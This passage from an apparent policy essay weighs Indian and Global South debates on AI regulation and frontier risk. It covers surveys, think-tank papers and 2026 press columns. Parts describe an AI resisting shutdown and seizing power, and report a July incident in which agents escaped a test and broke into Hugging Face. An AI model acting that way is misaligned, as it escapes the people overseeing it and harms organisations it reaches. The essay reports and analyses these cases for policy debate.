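Poushter and colleagues found that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI in 2025. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, people generally trusted their own country and the European Union more than the United States or China. It is not obvious what such widespread trust means, especially as India had no general law on AI.

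Confidence in government might explain why so few Indians are mainly concerned about AI. In the seven-country study, people with more confidence in their government were less likely to see AI as a risk, but the correlation was modest (−0.26) and accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences between people. The correlation was stronger for confidence in technology companies (−0.37), and people who had confidence in one tended to have confidence in the other. This suggests that some people are calmer about AI because they trust institutions in general, rather than because they trust regulators in particular.

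In Latin America, too, Cremaschi and colleagues found that people who distrusted institutions and were gloomy about the economy were the group most worried about jobs. But in 2023, 17 per cent of them strongly agreed that robots would take their job, only slightly more than the 15 per cent of the most trusting group who did. Trust therefore reduces fear only a little, if at all. Most urban Indians also told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, despite their high trust.

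Political loyalty is a better explanation for the Indian figure, provided it means loyalty to the country more than to a party. Support for the government alone cannot explain 89 per cent, because Narendra Modi's party won about 37 per cent of the vote in the 2024 election. Few respondents can have been judging the government's record on AI, because few Indians had heard a lot about AI when Pew interviewed them, and the government had not yet published its AI guidelines or made its rules on deepfakes. Respondents were more likely expressing confidence in India.

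The figure could also mean that Indians would accept rules if the government made them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they are demanding rules. Of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, India had the weakest agreement that AI requires regulation, and across all seven, trust in government did not predict support for regulation. Indians also preferred international rules to national ones, which is compatible with trusting India if they expect it to have a say in those rules. The Indian government could probably have regulated AI in 2025 without much public resistance, but it was under little public pressure to do so.

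## The argument over frontier risk in countries without frontier laboratories

Indian voters put little pressure on their government to regulate AI, and pollsters seldom ask people in the Global South about catastrophic risk. Arguments for and against prioritizing frontier risk there come mainly from researchers and newspaper columnists. Some see frontier risk as a rich-country concern that distracts from urgent problems. Others argue that a catastrophe would cross borders and do the most damage in poorly protected states, or that poorer countries need safe AI in order to develop.

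### A rich countries' agenda

The case against making frontier risk a priority has three premises: rich countries decide which dangers of AI get international attention, poorer governments have few experts and little money for AI policy, and the harms their citizens already face are more urgent than a catastrophe that may never happen. If all three are true, a poorer government that works on frontier risk diverts experts and money from its citizens' more urgent problems.

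Rich countries certainly dominate the debate on AI ethics. Vijayakumar (2024), in *AI Ethics for the Global South*, a paper for the Indian think tank RIS, cites a Council of Europe list of more than 450 documents on the subject and says that European and North American countries have written most of the policies. She sorts the worries of scholars writing about the Global South under four headings:

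- Extractivism is the fear that rich countries and their companies will take data, minerals and cheap labour from poorer ones and keep most of the profit.
- Exclusion means that people or whole countries lose out, for example when a company replaces an offshore call centre with AI.
- Ethnocentrism is the treatment of one culture's values as universal, both in AI systems and in the rules for them.
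- Enforcement refers to the weakness of voluntary guidelines, which leave poorer countries with little means of holding foreign companies to account.

None of the four is about weapons or loss of control. But Vijayakumar does not argue that frontier risk is exaggerated, and she mentions superintelligence only in passing. The northern agenda she criticises is mostly about privacy and trustworthy systems in fields such as health care. She comes closest to frontier AI when she warns that a strategic breakthrough in the North could lead to new export controls, and her fear there is of exclusion. Her paper is good evidence of who dominates the debate, but not of frontier risk pushing other subjects aside.

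*India's opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, an article in India's World, describes a debate torn between "elite safety concerns" and state control. It says that the Bletchley Declaration put preventing catastrophe ahead of mass deployment, and recommends that India offer a middle path that combines safety with large-scale use.

Vijayakumar also reviews national AI policies from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mauritius, Qatar and Thailand. She finds that their common themes are inclusivity, sustainable development, human rights, privacy and security, and accountability. Egypt, for instance, wants to use AI to bring marginalised people into welfare programmes. Thailand mentions lethal autonomous weapons, but she reports nothing in any of the policies about losing control of a powerful model. Most of the policies date from 2018 to 2021, before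 ChatGPT, so the omission is not a considered rejection of frontier risk. They also borrow heavily from OECD and UNESCO principles, so they may not show what is distinctive about opinion in the Global South.

There is less evidence that work on frontier risk displaces work on other harms. The Indian government's only binding rules on a specific AI danger are about deepfakes, and the first safety projects it funded are about bias, privacy and similar subjects. The summits are a better example of displacement, because Britain kept discrimination and job losses off the Bletchley agenda. But the New Delhi declaration of 2026 dropped frontier risk without making room for present harms, nearly all of which it also omits.

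Work on frontier risks can also help with present harms. An inspector with the power to make a company report an escaped AI agent could use the same power to ask why its hiring software rejects women. That would address Vijayakumar's concern about enforcement, and she also wants a binding agreement on standards for safe and responsible AI. The objection that frontier risks draw attention from present harms still has force in a small ministry, where an official who spends the week on biological weapons has no time left for biased welfare software.

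### Who would suffer most

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues define "highly capable AI" as systems that can do economically valuable work at or above human level. They expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that businesses and governments everywhere will adopt them, whoever builds them, and that long-standing weaknesses will make the damage worse in the Global South (which they define to exclude China and Singapore). They conclude that Global South countries should try to influence the technology while companies are still developing it.

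The paper covers six dangers:

| Danger | Why poorer states are more exposed |
|---|---|
| A harsher economy | They compete on cheap labour, which AI could replace |
| Deadlier armed conflict | They have more wars, often with foreign suppliers of weapons |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Courts, regulators and civil society are weak |
| Manipulation | People trust technology more and have less schooling |
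| Cultural subordination | Models learn mainly from Western data and judgements |
| Mass death from AI with the wrong goals | No special exposure identified |

Abungu and colleagues reason in most detail about war. They argue that AI could let small groups launch large attacks, make fighting less politically damaging because fewer soldiers die, and set off automated exchanges of fire by mistake. One objection is that armed groups in poor countries could not get such weapons. They reply that foreign powers have reportedly supplied drones to the warring sides in Sudan, that groups could also buy from smugglers and commercial sellers, and that prices will fall. They also make a less familiar point about authoritarian rule, that a ruler might prefer AI to soldiers and police because it would be less likely to refuse an order out of conscience.

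The table's last row comes closest to what Britain meant by loss of control. Abungu and colleagues explain how an AI system might learn goals its makers did not intend, resist being shut down, gather resources and power, and eventually kill many people or even everyone. They call such deaths particularly unjust in countries that gained little from the technology, but give no reason why more people would die there. Extinction would kill people in rich and poor countries alike, so loss of control gives both the same reason to worry. The claim that poorer states would suffer most is fairly strong for unemployment, war and repression, but unsupported for loss of control. Engineered pathogens fall in between, since a country with few doctors would probably lose a larger share of its people in an epidemic.

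The best reply is that the danger is real but these governments can do little about it, so they should spend their money on risks they can reduce. Abungu and colleagues concede much of the claim that governments can do little. Users could get round a national ban with software that hides their location, and the data centres that run a model may be in another country. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society.

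Despite this objection, their recommendations would be worthwhile for a country with even a little influence, because the steps require few resources. Governments would appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, cover it in national policies, and form coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western states.

### Testing the claims of influence

A year earlier, Abungu, Malonza and Adan had argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence over catastrophic AI risk than most people assume. They describe one diplomatic channel and three technical ones, which involve where companies train models, who gives feedback on the models and who adapts them. A technical channel gives a government leverage over a foreign company only if the company cannot easily go elsewhere.

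India could train a powerful model on its own supercomputers. By 2023 it had built 18 under a national programme, but the fastest, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world, far from the frontier. Abungu and colleagues thought that national ambition and continued access to advanced chips might close the gap. But a government that built a frontier supercomputer out of national ambition would be reluctant to restrict its use. In September 2026, Business Standard reported that India was still mainly a user of models developed elsewhere.

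Foreign companies might also train models in data centres in the Global South. The 2023 paper cites an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide had the capacity for an AI supercomputer, which requires at least ten megawatts. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt in India over ten years. A host government could, in principle, demand safety checks before anyone trained a model there. However, the paper predicts that data centres will come partly because these governments are desperate for investment and will offer generous incentives. Governments that desperate are in no position to impose conditions. The United Arab Emirates has a better chance of doing so because its planned five-gigawatt campus, 500 times the ten-megawatt minimum, would be hard to replace quickly, although it depends on American partners.

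Feedback is a weaker channel of influence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train it. Many of these workers live in poorer countries, whose governments could regulate the work. But a developer can hire people elsewhere or have another AI model give the ratings, a method Abungu and colleagues themselves describe in the 2024 paper. Interrupting the work could also backfire, because developers use this feedback to make models behave better.

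Governments have more control over people who adapt open models within their borders. A group in São Paulo could retrain a downloadable model into a more dangerous one, and Brazil could make that a crime. The 2023 paper opens by quoting the claim that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country. This is a reason to close loopholes everywhere, but it gives no single country much influence, because Brazil cannot stop people from creating a dangerous model in California.

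The argument for the diplomatic channel rests on comparisons with climate change and intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that developing countries shaped international rules in both areas by promoting a particular story, for example that public health matters more than intellectual property. But in these cases developing countries mostly won more freedom for themselves. Persuading the United States and China to restrain their own companies would be much harder. Abungu and colleagues also warn that developing countries may come to believe that highly capable AI is crucial to their development.

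Events since 2023 support both the claim and the worry. As host of the 2026 summit, India had considerable influence over the declaration, which did not contain the word "risk". Singapore, by contrast, brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. Diplomacy is the most convincing of the four channels, but a country can use it to weaken safety rules as well as strengthen them.

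### Does safety help adoption?

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that countries do not have to choose between safety and development. They reason that safety measures create the trust that leads people and investors to adopt technology, and that failures are expensive, so spending on safety should speed up development. Adan also co-wrote the 2023 paper on influence, and Abungu co-wrote that paper and the one for CIGI, so much of this case comes from a small group of researchers.

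The evidence for this claim is mostly analogy. Wiaterek and colleagues attribute the wide spread of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile phone money service, to its institutional backing and strong security. M-PESA is a good example of a secure product winning customers, but not of regulation coming first, because Kenya's central bank let it start in 2007, four years before parliament passed a law on payment systems.

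Wiaterek and colleagues' other cases show only that failures are costly. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never produced power, a failure they blame on neglect of local risks. In 2022 a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP. Better computer security might have prevented the attack, but that does not show that testing AI models would have.

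One of their figures is wrong. They put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10 per cent of GDP, but the continent's GDP was more than $2 trillion. If the dollar figure is right, the share was about 0.2 per cent or less.

The argument about trust has a deeper problem, which is that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. If so, distrust can hardly be what holds back adoption, and shortages of electricity, money and skills are likelier obstacles. Abungu and colleagues treat this trust as a weakness, because trusting people are easier to manipulate. Both papers could be right if a scandal would destroy the existing trust, but neither gives an example of that happening with AI.

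Users can also judge a product only by the safety problems they notice. A clinic will stop using a chatbot that gives wrong doses, but it cannot notice that the same chatbot could help someone else make a pathogen, so its experience gives the developer no reason to fix the pathogen risk. The argument that safety helps adoption therefore works for reliability, fraud and privacy, but much less well for frontier risk. A better test of the argument would compare similar countries or industries before and after they introduced safety rules, but Wiaterek and colleagues cite no such comparison.

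### The slowdown debate in India

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development so that people could better understand the risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The call, made at about the time BRICS leaders were meeting in New Delhi, started an argument in the Indian press.

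Some writers doubted that a slowdown was possible. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, quotes the objection that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead". Others distrusted the people calling for one. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the company leaders may be serving their own interests, since a slowdown could protect the companies already ahead, but they add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

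The analysts cited by CNA thought India should prioritise wider adoption of AI, and the government took a similar view. But Amodei was asking companies to slow the development of more capable models, and Indian farmers, banks and hospitals could still use existing ones. India could adopt AI as fast as it liked during a pause and might find it easier to catch up, though better models for Indian languages might arrive later. So the analysts may be right about India's most urgent task without having given a reason to oppose a slowdown elsewhere.

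Mithun MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026) makes the fullest Indian case for a pause. He reports that the BRICS declaration recognised AI's risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development. He wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary agreement with a fixed review date. Under it, companies would let independent evaluators into their training systems, and governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more tests or a halt.

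Mithun MK adds that India should demand wider access to AI, public computing power and local-language systems in return for restraint, because a pause alone "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". Most American supporters of a pause have less reason to care about this condition. It answers the complaint about a rich countries' agenda better than any of the academic papers does, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach, since the United States and China would have to give up some of their lead as well as slow down.

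The White House accord of 29 September met a small part of his request. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reports that it provides for companies to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews. But the accord is voluntary, and India is not a party to it. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the Indian industry experts who opposed copying the accord suggested combining voluntary and binding measures. However, a framework for India would not determine whether frontier development slows.

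### "A bystander to superintelligence"

Two days after the accord, the columnist Ajay Kumar wrote that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026; "ahimsa" is the Indian term for non-violence), he warned that humanity could face extinction within this decade. He saw danger both in superintelligence itself and in its concentration in two countries.

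Kumar thinks AI's advance is unlikely to stop, so he asks for rules instead of a pause. Under his proposal, India would set capability thresholds and require more evidence before deployment at each one, much as laboratories need stricter protection for deadlier germs. He argues that rules based on how people use an AI system miss changes in what it can do. For example, a customer-service program might become able to find and correct a company's errors by itself. He also wants officials to have the power to act quickly when a new danger appears, as aviation authorities do.

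Under this plan, India could stop a company from selling a model that had failed its tests, but it could not control what happened to the model beforehand in an American laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, before any sale. Kumar's thresholds would therefore protect India more against misuse than against loss of control. To address loss of control, he relies on countries outside the United States and China cooperating to share information and help verify what companies do.

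Ravindran and Joshi focus more on why the July incident happened. They reject both popular explanations, that the agents "went rogue" and that they simply did what their training rewarded, and put more blame on commercial pressure. They argue that investors gave frontier companies huge sums on the promise of artificial general intelligence, and that the resulting pressure helps explain why a company ran such a powerful swarm of agents in an environment too weak to contain it. If they are right, better test environments would solve only part of the problem.

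The proposal for tiered access raises the question of who assigns the tiers. Anthropic used a form of tiered access in June 2026, when it restored access to its most capable models only for trusted American organisations. An Indian system could restrict who uses a powerful model within India, but it could not make a foreign company supply one.

### Facts, priorities and who decides

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Kumar bases the date for extinction on a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mithun MK mentions the same warning but says that no government should base policy on one researcher's worst case, and he relies on incidents instead. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The incidents prove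 that AI agents can escape from tests and do damage, which was speculation at the time of the Bletchley summit. They do not show how likely a much worse escape is, and neither writer gives a probability.

Timing and the distribution of harm are also factual questions. The CIGI paper's forecast, made in late 2024, is that highly capable AI will arrive between about 2029 and 2034, while Kumar fears extinction by 2030. Researchers could test the claim that poorer countries are more vulnerable by studying which of them lose the most from AI-assisted fraud, cyberattacks and automation, but this would not settle who would suffer most from an event that has never happened.

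Better evidence would not remove the disagreement about priorities. Two officials in Nairobi might agree on a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2035, and one might still give priority to correcting mistakes in welfare payments because they hurt people every day. How much this disagreement matters depends on the proposal. Testing models is cheap, and India spends so little on it that it could do much more without taking money from hospitals. A long pause in frontier development could delay better medicines or translation for people who need them badly, so a pause needs a stronger justification than testing does.

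Who should decide is a separate question, on which people who agree about the danger can disagree. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urges the government to shape AI safety for India's own benefit and as an example to emerging economies. Kumar wants India to lead cooperation outside the two AI powers. Vijayakumar, who hardly mentions superintelligence, also wants the Global South to unite behind an Indian model.

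Indian leadership would bring more people into the decision, but it would not give every poorer country a voice. Vijayakumar herself notes that Africa, the Pacific and the Caribbean are nearly absent from the policy debate. She cites other countries' agreements to use India Stack, India's open system for digital identity, payments and data sharing, as evidence that India can lead. But agreeing to use this system does not mean asking India to negotiate on a country's behalf about frontier AI.
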